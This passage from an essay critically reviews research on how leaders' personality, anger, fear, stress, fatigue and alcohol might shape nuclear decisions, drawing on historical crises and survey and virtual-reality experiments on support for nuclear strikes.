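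Knowing how a presidency turned out could affect both the personality ratings and the performance ratings. Lilienfeld and colleagues reply that the personality raters answered questions about ordinary personality and did not know that anyone would use their answers to score boldness. The results also barely changed when the researchers dropped the eight historians who had taken part in both the personality ratings and one of the performance surveys. Two British surveys gave similar results, though weaker in one. These checks rule out double-counting of a few people's opinions as the explanation. But British and American historians know the same history, so if a famous success makes a president look bold in retrospect, it will do so for all of them, and adding more raters would not remove that shared error.

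Greatness ratings are also an odd measure to use for nuclear risk, because a trait could predict greatness partly by leading to wars. The psychologist Dean Simonton found that presidents who led the country through more years of war tend to be rated higher (a correlation of 0.43), and that assassination adds about as much to a president's reputation as five years in office. When Lilienfeld and colleagues controlled for a formula of Simonton's that includes years in office, years of war and assassination, fearless dominance no longer significantly predicted overall performance, though it still predicted ratings of crisis management. They accept Simonton's view that being in the right place at the right time probably matters more to greatness than personality does.

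Grandiose narcissism is also linked to misconduct. Watts and colleagues found that it accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in unethical behavior and 23 per cent in facing impeachment proceedings, although only a handful of presidents have faced them. They argue that hindsight is unlikely to explain why the trait goes with both success and disgrace, since historians who simply admired a president would rate him well on everything. That is a good reply to the concern about general admiration or dislike, but a biographer who remembers Nixon as both effective and dishonest could still adjust different answers about his personality to fit each memory. Most of the links with good performance disappeared when the researchers allowed for extraversion, and the links with bad performance disappeared when they allowed for agreeableness. A narcissist's energy may therefore explain the good performance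 and his hostility the bad, and a voter who asks only whether a candidate is a narcissist will not distinguish between the two.

Lilienfeld said in Emory University's *Psychopathic boldness tied to U.S. presidential success* (2012) that fearless dominance might contribute either to reckless violence or to skillful leadership in a crisis. He and his colleagues looked for but did not find a point beyond which more of the trait made a president worse, but perhaps no president had enough of it to reach that point.

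Kennedy ranked second of the 42 presidents on fearless dominance and fifth on grandiose narcissism. Both traits are associated with risk-taking. Someone who had seen his scores in October 1962 might well have expected him to order the reprisal that he instead put off.

### Force and the length of wars

Decisions to use military force are more closely related to nuclear decisions than presidential greatness is. In *Presidential Personality*, Gallagher and Allen (2014) used presidents' Big Five scores and found that those high in excitement seeking, a facet of extraversion, were more likely to use force. Presidents who were more open to action, meaning readier to try new things, made less consistent decisions. This second result may matter more for nuclear weapons, because a leader who is no more warlike than others on average can still make more extreme decisions, and one of those would be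 enough for a catastrophe. In her earlier dissertation, *Who Ups the Ante?*, Gallagher reported mixed results for specific traits related to risk, but concluded that leaders' general appetite for risk affected their decisions to start conflicts. Hindsight is a problem here too, because anyone who rates a past president's taste for excitement already knows whether he sent troops abroad.

The psychologist David Winter largely avoided this problem by scoring presidents' need for power from the images of power in their inaugural addresses, which they gave before most of the events that historians judge them by. Presidents with a high need for power entered more wars, reached fewer peace accords and earned higher ratings for greatness, according to the summary in Simonton's UC Davis lecture slides (2015). Speechwriters complicate the measure, and a president who takes office when war is already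 likely has more reason to talk about power. Still, the results suggest that the link between personality and the use of force is not only a product of biographers' hindsight.

Harden studied how long wars lasted under the 19 presidents from 1897 to the end of George W. Bush's term, who took part in 11 wars. He built his narcissism scores from the same historians' ratings. *US presidential narcissism linked to longer wars* (Grabmeier, 2022) reports that the eight presidents who scored above average spent an average of 613 days at war, against 136 for the other eleven. In a separate analysis of whether the country was at war in a given year, each additional standard deviation of narcissism multiplied the odds of war by about 3.6, after allowing for the president's party, age and military experience, the Cold War and several other factors. Harden argues that narcissists keep fighting until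 they can present the result as a win because they can't bear to look like losers.

The difference in averages depends heavily on three men. Lyndon Johnson, Nixon and Franklin Roosevelt account for 84 per cent of the narcissistic group's days at war, and Johnson and Nixon were fighting the same war. Without these three, the group's average falls to 154 days. This drop shows how much the difference depends on Vietnam and the Second World War, though excluding the three men is not a fair test of the theory because they are among its strongest cases. Theodore Roosevelt had the second highest narcissism score and no days at war as president, while Truman scored below average and had 1,063. Harden's main statistical models supported his theory, but in most versions of an alternative model with fewer assumptions about how wars end, the effect of narcissism fell just short of statistical significance.

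Raters could have distorted the narcissism scores, though not the days at war, which come from the historical record. Low modesty and low straightforwardness both raise a president's score, as Grabmeier explains. Historians who knew how long the Vietnam War had continued under Johnson and Nixon, and what the two presidents told the public about it, may have marked them down on both traits. Expert surveys that score leaders before later events would remove this problem. *Can anyone be objective about Donald Trump?* (Nai and Maier, 2021) used such surveys for Dutch and German leaders in 2017, but it would take decades to follow enough leaders.

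In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2020), Harden argued that narcissistic presidents prefer to confront high-status states, and to do it alone. Most such states now have nuclear weapons or an ally that does, so even a weak preference would be dangerous.

Harden compared Eisenhower in Korea with Nixon in Vietnam to show how narcissism might prolong a war. Both were Republicans who inherited an Asian war from a Democrat. Eisenhower, who scored well below average on narcissism, had an armistice within about six months of taking office, while Nixon took four years to get a peace agreement. Nixon considered using nuclear weapons but turned down a plan that might have included them. Despite Eisenhower's low narcissism score, his administration agreed on a contingency plan to attack Manchuria and China with atomic weapons if the talks in Korea failed.

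## Emotional state: anger, fear, stress and exhaustion in a crisis

Eisenhower's low narcissism score describes how he usually behaved, but even a mild person can be furious, frightened or exhausted during a crisis. The third premise of the argument from temperament is that such passing states affect what leaders choose. These states are in one respect easier to study than lasting temperament, which researchers cannot change for an experiment. Researchers can make some people angry or keep them awake, and then compare their choices with other people's.

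### Anger and fear

*Fear, anger, and risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001) argued that anger and fear, though both unpleasant, have opposite effects on judgment. An angry person tends to feel certain about what has happened and able to act on it, while a frightened person feels uncertain and powerless, and these feelings carry over to unrelated questions. In their studies, fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and preferred safe options, while angry people, much like happy people, made optimistic estimates and preferred risky options. Lerner and others found a similar pattern among Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those who were mainly angry thought further attacks less likely than those who were mainly afraid, and supported tougher policies, according to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003).

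The original result has only partly held up. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated three of the 2001 studies with 780 Americans. They confirmed the pattern for optimism about risk in general, but not for bad events considered separately or for choices between safe and risky options. The two results that were not confirmed are the most relevant to nuclear decisions. The three studies also compared people who are usually angry or fearful, so they show little about what a burst of anger does.

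Ferrer, Maclay and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking*, made people angry by having them write about an infuriating experience and watch a film clip. The participants then pumped up balloons on a screen. Each pump earned five cents, but a balloon could burst at any pump up to the 64th, which wiped out its earnings. Angry players took more risks in the first experiment but not in the second. In a combined analysis of three experiments, anger increased risk-taking more in men than in women. Nearly all leaders of nuclear states have been men, though few of them resembled the students in these experiments. The angry men also earned more than the calm men, because calm players tended to stop before 32 pumps, the best stopping point. Taking extra risk may not help in a nuclear crisis as it did in this game.

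*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined results from 9,544 people. The average correlation between fear and caution was 0.22, but individual results ranged from 0.84 to −0.52, with negative values meaning that frightened people took more risks. Stronger fear did not reliably produce more caution. The paper left out fear of the risk that people were deciding about, which is the kind of fear a president would mostly feel after a missile warning.

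The effect may reverse when the risk comes from another person. Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez (2012), in *Emotion, Decision, and Risk*, found that frightened people were more cautious than angry people when betting on a lottery, but less cautious when the outcome depended on someone else's choice. In a nuclear crisis, the main unknown is often what the other leader will do.

### When there is no safe option

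Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *Don't Be So Confident in Nuclear Decision-Making*, write that both fear and anger can lead leaders to take risks they would otherwise avoid. This may be consistent with the finding that fear makes people cautious, because most experiments offer a plainly safe option, such as ten dollars for certain. A president who hears a missile warning has no safe option, since either launching or waiting could be a disastrous mistake.

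Fear could make a launch more likely by making a reported attack seem more likely to be real. Suppose a president needs to be 98 per cent sure of an attack before launching, and would put the probability at 95 per cent when calm but 99 per cent when frightened. With the same values and the same briefing, the president would launch only when frightened. Anger may be more dangerous in a regional war, when the president is deciding whether to answer a small nuclear strike. If anger makes people optimistic about risk, an angry president might underestimate the chance that the opponent would escalate further.

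*The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* (Post, Slovic and McDermott, 2026) describes a survey that asked people to imagine a coercive attack on the United States. In a military sample, 89 per cent expected to feel high levels of anger and 29 per cent high levels of fear. At least 18 per cent must therefore have expected both, a combination that experiments on one emotion at a time do not test.

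These are only predictions of feelings. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson have found that people often overestimate how strongly they will react to future events. Members of the armed forces may also be more willing to predict anger than fear. Post, Slovic and McDermott do not report how many people answered or the exact question. Their result is still plausible. Wayne (2023), in *Terrified or Enraged?*, argues that where terrorism is rare, anger may shape the public's response to it more than fear does.

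The timing of an emotion matters as well as its strength. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argue in *Risk as Feelings* (2001) that what people feel at the moment of choosing can differ from their considered view of the risk, and that the feeling often determines the choice. If a leader acts on a feeling, it can affect later decisions even after it has passed. By several accounts, Kennedy was angry at first that Khrushchev had deceived him about the missiles in Cuba. If he had announced an ultimatum immediately, he might have felt bound to carry it out after he had calmed down. Because a display of anger may be useful in bargaining, an opponent cannot be sure whether it is real.

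### Stress and time pressure

Acute stress affects the body through a fast system and a slow one. Adrenaline raises the heart rate and alertness within seconds, while the hormone cortisol usually peaks 20 to 30 minutes after the stress begins. Langer et al. (2025) suggest that how stress affects people's control of their emotions depends on which system is dominant. In the 11 stress studies they reviewed, stress sometimes weakened this control, sometimes improved it and sometimes made no difference. Giving people cortisol mostly helped, but only three studies tested this. If cortisol does help, it might come too late for a president deciding whether to launch, because on Blair's timetable for a missile attack, the president would have decided before cortisol peaked.

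The evidence that stress impairs thinking is firmer. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), a meta-analysis, found that stress weakened working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Stress also made it harder to switch between ways of looking at a problem. A president would need both abilities to compare several strike options over the telephone.

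Stress has a small effect on risk-taking. Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand (2016) pooled 32 experiments with 1,829 people and found that stress increased risky and disadvantageous choices by about 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was somewhat larger when taking risks was a bad strategy, and close to zero otherwise. Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016) found no effect in *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*. They tested 120 people on two days, using the "cold pressor" test, in which people hold a hand or arm in ice water. Stress also doesn't seem to make people generally impatient. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, found that it did not increase people's preference for a smaller sum now over a larger one later.

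The effect of stress, like that of fear, may depend on whether the risk involves another person. In *The Effects of Social Context and Acute Stress on Decision Making*, stressed people gambled more money than unstressed people but entrusted less to a partner. A leader who reacted this way in a crisis might take more military risks and be less willing to rely on an opponent's assurances.

Time pressure is different from stress, since people can hurry without feeling overwhelmed. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli and colleagues, 2024) combined 213 results from 65,574 people. Time pressure reduced risk-taking in 61.5 per cent of the results and increased it in the rest. It was more likely to make people cautious when they faced losses rather than gains, and when they had read or heard about the risk rather than learned it from experience. Both conditions apply to a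 missile warning, but a cautious president might still think that launching was the less risky choice.

### Sleep, alcohol and medication

Leaders have more time to think when a crisis lasts for days, but they also have less time to sleep. Choong, Byrne and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of people's ability to hold back an action in *A meta-analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation on inhibitory control* (2024). In one common task, people press a button for every letter except X. In another, they have to stop a response they have already begun. Sleep loss reduced performance on each task by a little under half a standard deviation, so the average tired person did worse than about 68 per cent of rested people.

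Palmer, Bower and colleagues combined 154 studies in *Sleep loss and emotion* and found that lack of sleep raised anxiety by about 0.6 standard deviations but weakened people's responses to emotional pictures and similar material. A tired leader might therefore be more anxious but less moved by a description of what a strike would do. The researchers excluded soldiers, pilots and medical staff, who are most used to working without sleep, so the effects on experienced officials could be smaller.

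Whether sleep loss makes people take more risks seems to depend on the task. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, kept 37 male students awake for 36 hours. The students made riskier choices and became worse at learning from bad results. But *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback* found that two nights of short sleep did not increase people's tendency to gamble when the task gave no feedback. Worse learning from feedback would do more harm in a regional war, where leaders have to learn from how an opponent responds to each move, than in a president's decision whether to launch, where feedback comes too late to use. *The impact of sleep loss on decision making* (2025) reanalyzed earlier data and found that sleep loss also made people's choices more random and less sensitive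 to what the options were worth. Tiredness, like openness to action, could therefore make extreme decisions more likely.

Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid compared sleep loss with alcohol in 1997. After 17 hours awake, people did about as badly on a test of hand-eye coordination as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent, the legal limit for driving in many countries. The test did not measure judgment, but alcohol affects that too. Claude Steele and Robert Josephs described "alcohol myopia", in which a drunk person notices whatever is most obvious, such as an insult, and gives less weight to more distant concerns, such as what will happen after hitting back. If the most obvious thing is a reason for restraint, alcohol can make the person more restrained, but in a military crisis the provocation will often be more obvious than the reasons for restraint.

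Medicines affect people's minds in different ways. Sedatives can slow thinking and weaken memory, and high doses of steroids can make people agitated or elated. Stimulants keep tired people alert, but they may still misjudge how well they are doing. In a study by Joseph Baranski and Ross Pigeau, volunteers kept awake for 64 hours overestimated their own performance if they took modafinil, but not if they took amphetamine. Knowing that a leader takes a medicine is therefore of little use without knowing the drug, the dose and what the leader would be like without it.

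### Whether a leader should feel nothing

Feeling nothing about a nuclear decision might not help a leader make it well. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio gave the best-known argument that people need emotion to make good decisions. He described a patient, "Elliot", whose frontal lobes had been damaged by a tumor and the operation to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and could list the likely consequences of each option. But he felt little about any of them, could not choose one, and lost his job, his savings and his marriage.

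Damasio, Antoine Bechara and others tested the idea with a card game. Two of the four decks paid large prizes but carried even larger losses, while the other two paid small prizes and made money over time. Healthy players learned to prefer the better decks. They also began to sweat slightly before choosing from a bad deck, sometimes before they could explain what was wrong with it. Patients with damage like Elliot's lacked this reaction and kept choosing the bad decks. Damasio concluded that bodily feelings help people avoid options that have hurt them before.

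Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned this conclusion in 2004. They asked players more detailed questions and found that most knew which decks were better, so they may not have needed a bodily warning. In a 2005 study led by Baba Shiv, in which Damasio took part, patients with damage to emotional areas of the brain did better than healthy people. Players could bet a dollar on a coin toss that paid $2.50 or nothing, so betting every time was the best strategy. The patients bet in about 84 per cent of rounds and the healthy players in 58 per cent, because the healthy players became timid after losing. Emotion can improve decisions or make them worse, depending on whether the thing people feel wary of is really dangerous.

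Fear of nuclear war may have helped to prevent it. After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had been scared, and that it would have been insane not to be. He had an interest in presenting his retreat as good sense, but his actions fit what he said. But fear that the enemy is about to strike can be a reason to fire first. Fear of what a nuclear war would do may also be weaker than it should be, since people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of deaths. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) discusses this tendency as "psychic numbing".

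### The submarine B-59

On the evening of 27 October 1962, hours after Soviet troops shot down the U-2 over Cuba, the Soviet submarine B-59 surfaced among American warships in the Atlantic. According to American deck logs, the ships had dropped practice depth charges and hand grenades to signal it to surface. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo.

The best-known account of what happened on board comes from Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer who described it publicly about forty years later. He remembered temperatures above 45 degrees Celsius, foul air and men fainting. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow and thought war might already have begun. According to Orlov, Savitsky lost his temper and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but calmed down after talking to the political officer and to Vasily Arkhipov, the chief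 of staff of the submarine brigade. Savitsky then decided to surface.

Some other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky gave this order. In his 1997 recollections, Arkhipov focused on a different danger, after the submarine had surfaced. American aircraft flew low overhead, shining searchlights and firing guns, which the captain could have mistaken for an attack. Orlov described a conversation rather than a vote, unlike the popular version of the story, in which three officers had to agree to fire and only Arkhipov refused.

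If Orlov was right, this is the clearest known case of an emotional state bringing someone close to using a nuclear weapon. But Savitsky was angry, exhausted, overheated and short of good air, so it is hard to say which state was responsible. He also believed, mistakenly but reasonably, that he might be at war, and a calm captain with the same belief might have prepared the torpedo too.

### Nixon in 1973 and 1974

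The records of Nixon's condition are better because Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser and secretary of state, had his telephone calls transcribed. On 11 October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the British prime minister wanted to speak to Nixon. Kissinger told his deputy to put off the call because Nixon had been "loaded" when Kissinger last talked to him.

On the night of 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned that he might send troops to the Middle East on his own. Nixon had provoked calls for his impeachment four days earlier by forcing out the Watergate special prosecutor. The transcripts show that Kissinger asked Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, whether to wake the president, and Haig said no. Kissinger, Haig, the defense secretary James Schlesinger and a few others then met without Nixon and put American forces around the world, including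 nuclear forces, on higher alert.

Nixon later wrote as if he had directed the response. Historians disagree about how much he knew that night, and whether he was drunk, exhausted or asleep. Whichever is true, the officials in the room settled the details of a nuclear alert without him. His condition may have affected the crisis mainly by changing who made the decision, a possibility that experiments on individual choice leave out.

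In August 1974, as Nixon prepared to resign, Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check any unusual order from the White House with him or Kissinger before carrying it out. Newspapers reported such a precaution within weeks, and Schlesinger later confirmed it in outline, but no written instruction has come to light. Accounts differ on whether he was worried about nuclear weapons or about Nixon using troops to stay in office. The story is good evidence that a senior colleague distrusted Nixon's state of mind, but nobody has produced evidence that Nixon considered a nuclear strike.

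### Yeltsin in January 1995

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, and it landed far from Russia. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and had talked to his military leaders while they tracked the rocket.

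There is no reliable evidence about whether Yeltsin had been drinking that morning or what he felt, though people often tell this story as a narrow escape involving a president known for heavy drinking. Some specialists, including Pavel Podvig, doubt that Russia came close to launching, since a single rocket heading away from the country looked little like an American attack. Yeltsin also had a reason to play up the episode, because the war in Chechnya was going badly and the briefcase made him look in command. The case shows that a false alarm can reach a head of state, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how Yeltsin's emotional state affected his judgment.

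### From usual temperament to a single hour

Temperament affects how leaders feel in a crisis, since irritable people get angry more often and anxious people are more easily frightened. But it is only one of many influences on what a person feels in a particular hour, and that feeling is only one of many influences on the choice. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that proneness to anger correlates 0.3 with a leader's anger during that hour, and that this anger correlates 0.2 with a decision to strike. If proneness to anger is linked to striking only through this anger, the two correlate only 0.06. If one leader in a hundred would strike, a leader two standard deviations more prone to anger than average would have about a 1.4 per cent chance of doing so.

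Measured links between emotional traits and risk-taking are similarly weak. *Emotion-related impulsivity and risky decision-making* combined studies of 14,957 people and found that those who tend to act rashly when emotional took only slightly more risks in tests (a standardized effect of 0.086). Hurd, Price and De Jesus (2024), in *Trait Anxiety and Domain-Specific Risk Taking*, found an average correlation of −0.04 between lasting anxiety and the risks people said they would take. Neither result comes from people in danger, so these traits might matter more in a real crisis, or less if the situation is so extreme that almost anyone would be frightened.

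Experience of a similar emergency may be a better guide. Arkhipov had been aboard the submarine K-19 in July 1961 when its reactor lost cooling and several of the crew received fatal doses of radiation. This may have helped him stay calm on B-59, though one case is not enough to show that it did. Savitsky's superiors also had the chance to watch him at sea before they gave him a submarine with a nuclear torpedo. If Orlov's account is accurate, they still did not foresee how he would react to being trapped underwater, in that heat, with explosions around him and no word from Moscow.

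## What experiments on nuclear choices have found

Researchers can give thousands of people the same imaginary crisis and change one detail at a time to see which ones affect their choices. These studies come closer to a nuclear decision than balloon and lottery tasks do. But no laboratory could reproduce the evening Savitsky faced, and his superiors could not have staged it in advance to see how he would behave. Most participants have also been ordinary Americans answering questions online.

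### The Iran scenario

The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino designed the scenario that many later studies vary. In their 2017 survey, Americans read about a war with Iran that the United States would eventually win, but only after another 20,000 American soldiers had died. The president could instead end the war with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. Sagan and Valentino meant the choice to resemble Truman's in 1945, when the alternative to the bomb seemed to be an invasion of Japan.

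About 56 per cent of respondents favored the strike when it would kill 100,000 civilians and about 48 per cent when it would kill 2 million, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025). In both versions about 59 per cent said they would support a president who ordered it, so some people who did not favor the strike would still have backed it. Republicans, people over 60 and supporters of the death penalty were more likely to favor it. In a later comparison, Sagan, Valentino and Janina Dill found less support for nuclear use in Britain than in the United States, France or Israel.

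The scenario removes most of the uncertainty that makes real nuclear decisions hard. Respondents learn how many people will die either way and that the bomb will work. Iran has no nuclear weapons to fire back, and respondents face no time pressure. Their answers show how they weigh the lives of American soldiers against those of Iranian civilians, but provide very little evidence of how they would judge a doubtful warning or guess an opponent's next move.

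### American deaths and Iranian deaths

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, repeated the experiment with colleagues in 2020 and then extended it. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, which he published with four co-authors in June 2026, reports 14 versions run with 2,957 American adults, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each person first chose between continuing the ground war and a single nuclear strike. Two versions tested a separate point, and the other twelve gave these results.

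| American deaths expected in the ground war | Chose a strike killing 100,000 civilians | Chose a strike killing 2 million civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 25.5% | 24.7% |
| 8,000 | 35.5% | 31.9% |
| 20,000 | 45.9% | 35.9% |
| 40,000 | 50.0% | 35.9% |

Each percentage comes from about 200 people, so differences of a few points mean little. But the rise down each column is large, and because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the expected deaths must have caused most of it. The top row is weaker evidence because the researchers added that version five weeks after the others, and Iran had fired a large salvo of missiles at Israel in the meantime. If the attack affected the answers, though, it probably increased support for a strike, so the timing is unlikely to explain the low figures in that row.

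More than a fifth of respondents would have killed 100,000 civilians, or even 2 million, when only 100 American soldiers were at risk. The researchers take this to show how strongly people react to any loss of their own troops. But some respondents may have wanted to avenge earlier deaths more than to save the 100 soldiers. In the news story for the 100-death version, printed in the supplement to *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Iran has already sunk an American aircraft carrier and killed 2,403 sailors, the number of Americans who died in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

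When 1,000 or fewer American deaths were expected, people were about as willing to support a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million civilians as one that would kill 100,000. Slovic attributes this to psychic numbing, which would make two such large death tolls feel much the same. But at this stage nobody had seen both tolls, and people find it hard to judge how large a number is without something to compare it with. Once the expected American deaths reached 20,000 or 40,000, respondents could compare the civilian toll with that figure, and support for the two strikes diverged. One respondent wrote that 40,000 was a large share of 100,000 "but tiny compared with 2 million". People can also disregard the death tolls on principle. Someone who believes that using a nuclear weapon is always wrong will reject both strikes, and many who chose the ground war gave reasons of that kind.

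The two remaining versions offered a strike that would cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000. It attracted less support than the strike that cut them from 8,000 to zero, although both saved 8,000 soldiers. Numbing would explain this, because saving 8,000 lives feels less important when the total loss is larger. But if 12,000 soldiers still die after a strike, it has also done less to end the war, which is a sensible reason to support it less.

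Women supported the strikes more than men did in all ten versions that gave a number of American deaths, and less than men in the two that gave none. Women who preferred a strike were more likely than men to call that preference slight. Their comments suggest that they wanted to protect the troops. Protective people do not always favor restraint, and whether they do may depend on whose lives the briefing puts first.

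### Adding a second bomb

Later in the survey, all respondents chose again, this time from three options: the ground war, a nuclear strike killing 100,000 civilians and one killing 2 million. Among the half who had earlier been offered only the ground war and the larger strike, the share choosing a nuclear strike rose from 27.6 to 40.0 per cent, partly because 169 people switched from the ground war to the smaller strike. One of them said they hated thinking this way but found it "kind of like a bargain".

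The researchers argue that the larger strike made the smaller one look acceptable by comparison. But many of these people may have been consistent. Someone who would accept 100,000 civilian deaths to save 20,000 soldiers, but not 2 million deaths, should turn down the larger strike and then accept the smaller one.

The other half of the sample provides a better test, because these participants had already chosen or rejected the smaller strike before they saw the larger one. Scientific American compares the expected result, which psychologists call the decoy effect, to cinema popcorn, where a medium size that costs almost as much as the large makes the large look like a good deal. In this half of the sample, overall support for a nuclear strike hardly changed, rising from 31.6 to 32.2 per cent. Thirty-nine people switched from the ground war to the smaller strike after seeing the larger one,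 and 36 switched the other way, some of them apparently appalled by seeing the two death tolls side by side.

The order of the options affected people's choices. Both groups ended up with the same three options, but 40.0 per cent of those who had started with the larger strike chose to use a nuclear weapon, compared with 32.2 per cent of those who had started with the smaller one. An adviser who opens a briefing with an enormous strike could therefore unintentionally make a smaller one easier to accept.

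Leaving an option off the list may also matter. The political scientist Sharon Weiner found that more people declined to launch when "don't launch" was listed as a choice than when they saw only strikes with different death tolls. The additional refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Presidents can always refuse, but Weiner's result suggests that some people who would rather not launch don't think of refusing unless someone mentions it.

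### Punitiveness or politics?

Slovic's team also asked whether a certain kind of person favors nuclear strikes. In the 2020 study, support had risen steadily with the number of punitive policies people favored on abortion, guns, immigration and the death penalty. For *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* the researchers expanded this into an index with one point for each of eight views:

- support for the death penalty for murder
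- belief in Hell
- the view that the country needs "a mighty leader" to destroy sinfulness and radical new ways
- the view that some people deserve to suffer
- the view that Confederate monuments should stay in public places
- support for banning most abortions once there is a fetal heartbeat
- the view that protecting gun rights matters more than controlling guns
- support for closing the southern border to stop illegal immigration

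The researchers classed people with five or more points as highly punitive and people with zero or one as low in punitiveness. In the high group, 47 per cent chose the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, compared with 10 per cent in the low group. This difference is about as large as the effect of raising the expected American deaths from 100 to 40,000. However, the researchers could not assign punitiveness at random, so they cannot be sure that it caused the difference.

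Circumstances had a large effect on both groups. In the low group, 1 per cent (1 of 69 people) chose the smaller strike when it would save 100 soldiers, compared with 29 per cent (18 of 62) when it would save 40,000. In the high group, the share rose from 42 to 65 per cent, but only 19 per cent chose the strike in the version that mentioned no American deaths. A person's score would therefore be a poor guide to their choice unless we also knew which version they had read.

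The index is also strongly associated with party. Some 67.6 per cent of Republicans were in the high group, compared with 7.7 per cent of Democrats. The next table shows how many people at each level chose the strike they were first offered.

| Punitiveness | Democrats, smaller strike | Republicans, smaller strike | Democrats, larger strike | Republicans, larger strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9% of 353 | 23.1% of 13 | 7.5% of 332 | 7.7% of 13 |
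| Medium | 33.3% of 204 | 37.8% of 180 | 27.5% of 211 | 30.0% of 170 |
| High | 46.7% of 45 | 46.9% of 382 | 38.3% of 47 | 43.1% of 401 |
| All | 20.6% of 602 | 43.5% of 575 | 17.1% of 590 | 38.5% of 584 |

Republicans were more than twice as likely as Democrats to choose either strike, but most of the gap disappears among people with similar scores. If the Democrats had been distributed across the three levels in the same proportions as the Republicans, about 42 per cent of them would have chosen the smaller strike. The researchers conclude that the apparent hawkishness of Republicans is psychological rather than political.

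The almost perfect match in the high group is partly luck. Only 45 highly punitive Democrats considered the smaller strike, and 21 of them chose it, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 32 to 61 per cent. The medium group is a better comparison because it has about 200 people from each party, and the parties differed by less than five points. Party probably adds little once the index score is known.

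The index may still measure politics rather than psychology. At least three of its eight items, on guns, abortion and the border, concern issues that are among the most divisive between the American parties. An index of opinions on taxes, trade unions and climate policy would also separate most Republicans from most Democrats, and comparing people with the same score on it would probably shrink the party gap on nuclear strikes, even though those opinions are not a temperament.

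The researchers report that the items agree reasonably well (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the items would agree whether people answered them out of a desire to punish or out of loyalty to a party. The researchers acknowledge that the items overlap with authoritarianism, traditional morality and party identification. At one point in their supplement, they call the items "punitive/authoritarian/racist domestic policies", a much broader description than punitiveness.

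Party cannot be the whole explanation, because the index also distinguishes among Democrats. Conservative ideology could explain some of that, since some Democrats are more conservative than others. Better evidence for a desire to punish comes from Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein, who found in 2020 that belief in retribution was linked to support for nuclear strikes. A shorter index with only the items on the death penalty and "some people deserve to suffer" would help separate the desire to punish from party. So would following the same people while their party changed its position on one of the issues, or repeating the study in countries where guns and abortion do not divide the parties.

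This is a common weakness in the field. In *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) mapped 256 studies published since the Cold War and found little sign yet of a coherent research community. They recommend validated measures over ones written for a single survey.

On present evidence, the index measures a moral and political outlook that includes some desire to punish. It hardly measures temperament, since none of its eight questions is about losing one's temper, staying calm or being able to wait. It would also be of little use for judging leaders. It would put many Republican candidates in the highly punitive group because of their party's platform, yet more than half of the respondents in that group turned down even the smaller strike. Its question about Confederate monuments would also make no sense for Xi Jinping or Narendra Modi.

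### The Nuclear Biscuit

Weiner and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the Hamburg peace institute IFSH, tried to come closer to the president's experience with a virtual-reality simulation. Participants take the oath of office, then learn of an incoming nuclear attack. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, they have 15 minutes to respond, and the strikes on offer would kill between 5 million and 45 million people. If they wait longer, they may lose the American land-based missiles.

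The participants were Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, who took part between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Most of them launched, but accounts differ on how many, so "most" is safer than a percentage. Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, gives two-thirds, while another figure in circulation is 90 per cent of 79 participants. The Guardian's *'15 minutes to save the world'* quotes Kütt as saying that very few people decided not to respond, which fits the higher figure better. The project consisted of one experiment and two sets of controlled observations, so the two figures may describe different groups. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited transcripts of what participants did in the simulation and said afterwards, so other researchers should be able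 to check the count.

In the interviews, participants said they had wanted more information or found something unclear, but felt pressure to decide anyway. Weiner told Riles that people under this pressure fall back on learned language and habits, and think about protecting the missiles rather than human survival. Many launched despite a warning in the simulation that the alarm might be false. This supports Blair's complaint that the procedure pushes presidents toward launching. If most people launch, whatever their temperament, the deadline and the list of options deserve much of the blame.

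The simulation may exaggerate that pressure. People who volunteer to play the president probably expect to do something, and a mistaken launch in virtual reality kills nobody. Each participant faced the decision only once, so the minority who refused may have done so out of lasting caution, because they knew about past false alarms, or because of a doubt they might not have had a week later.

### Officials and wargames

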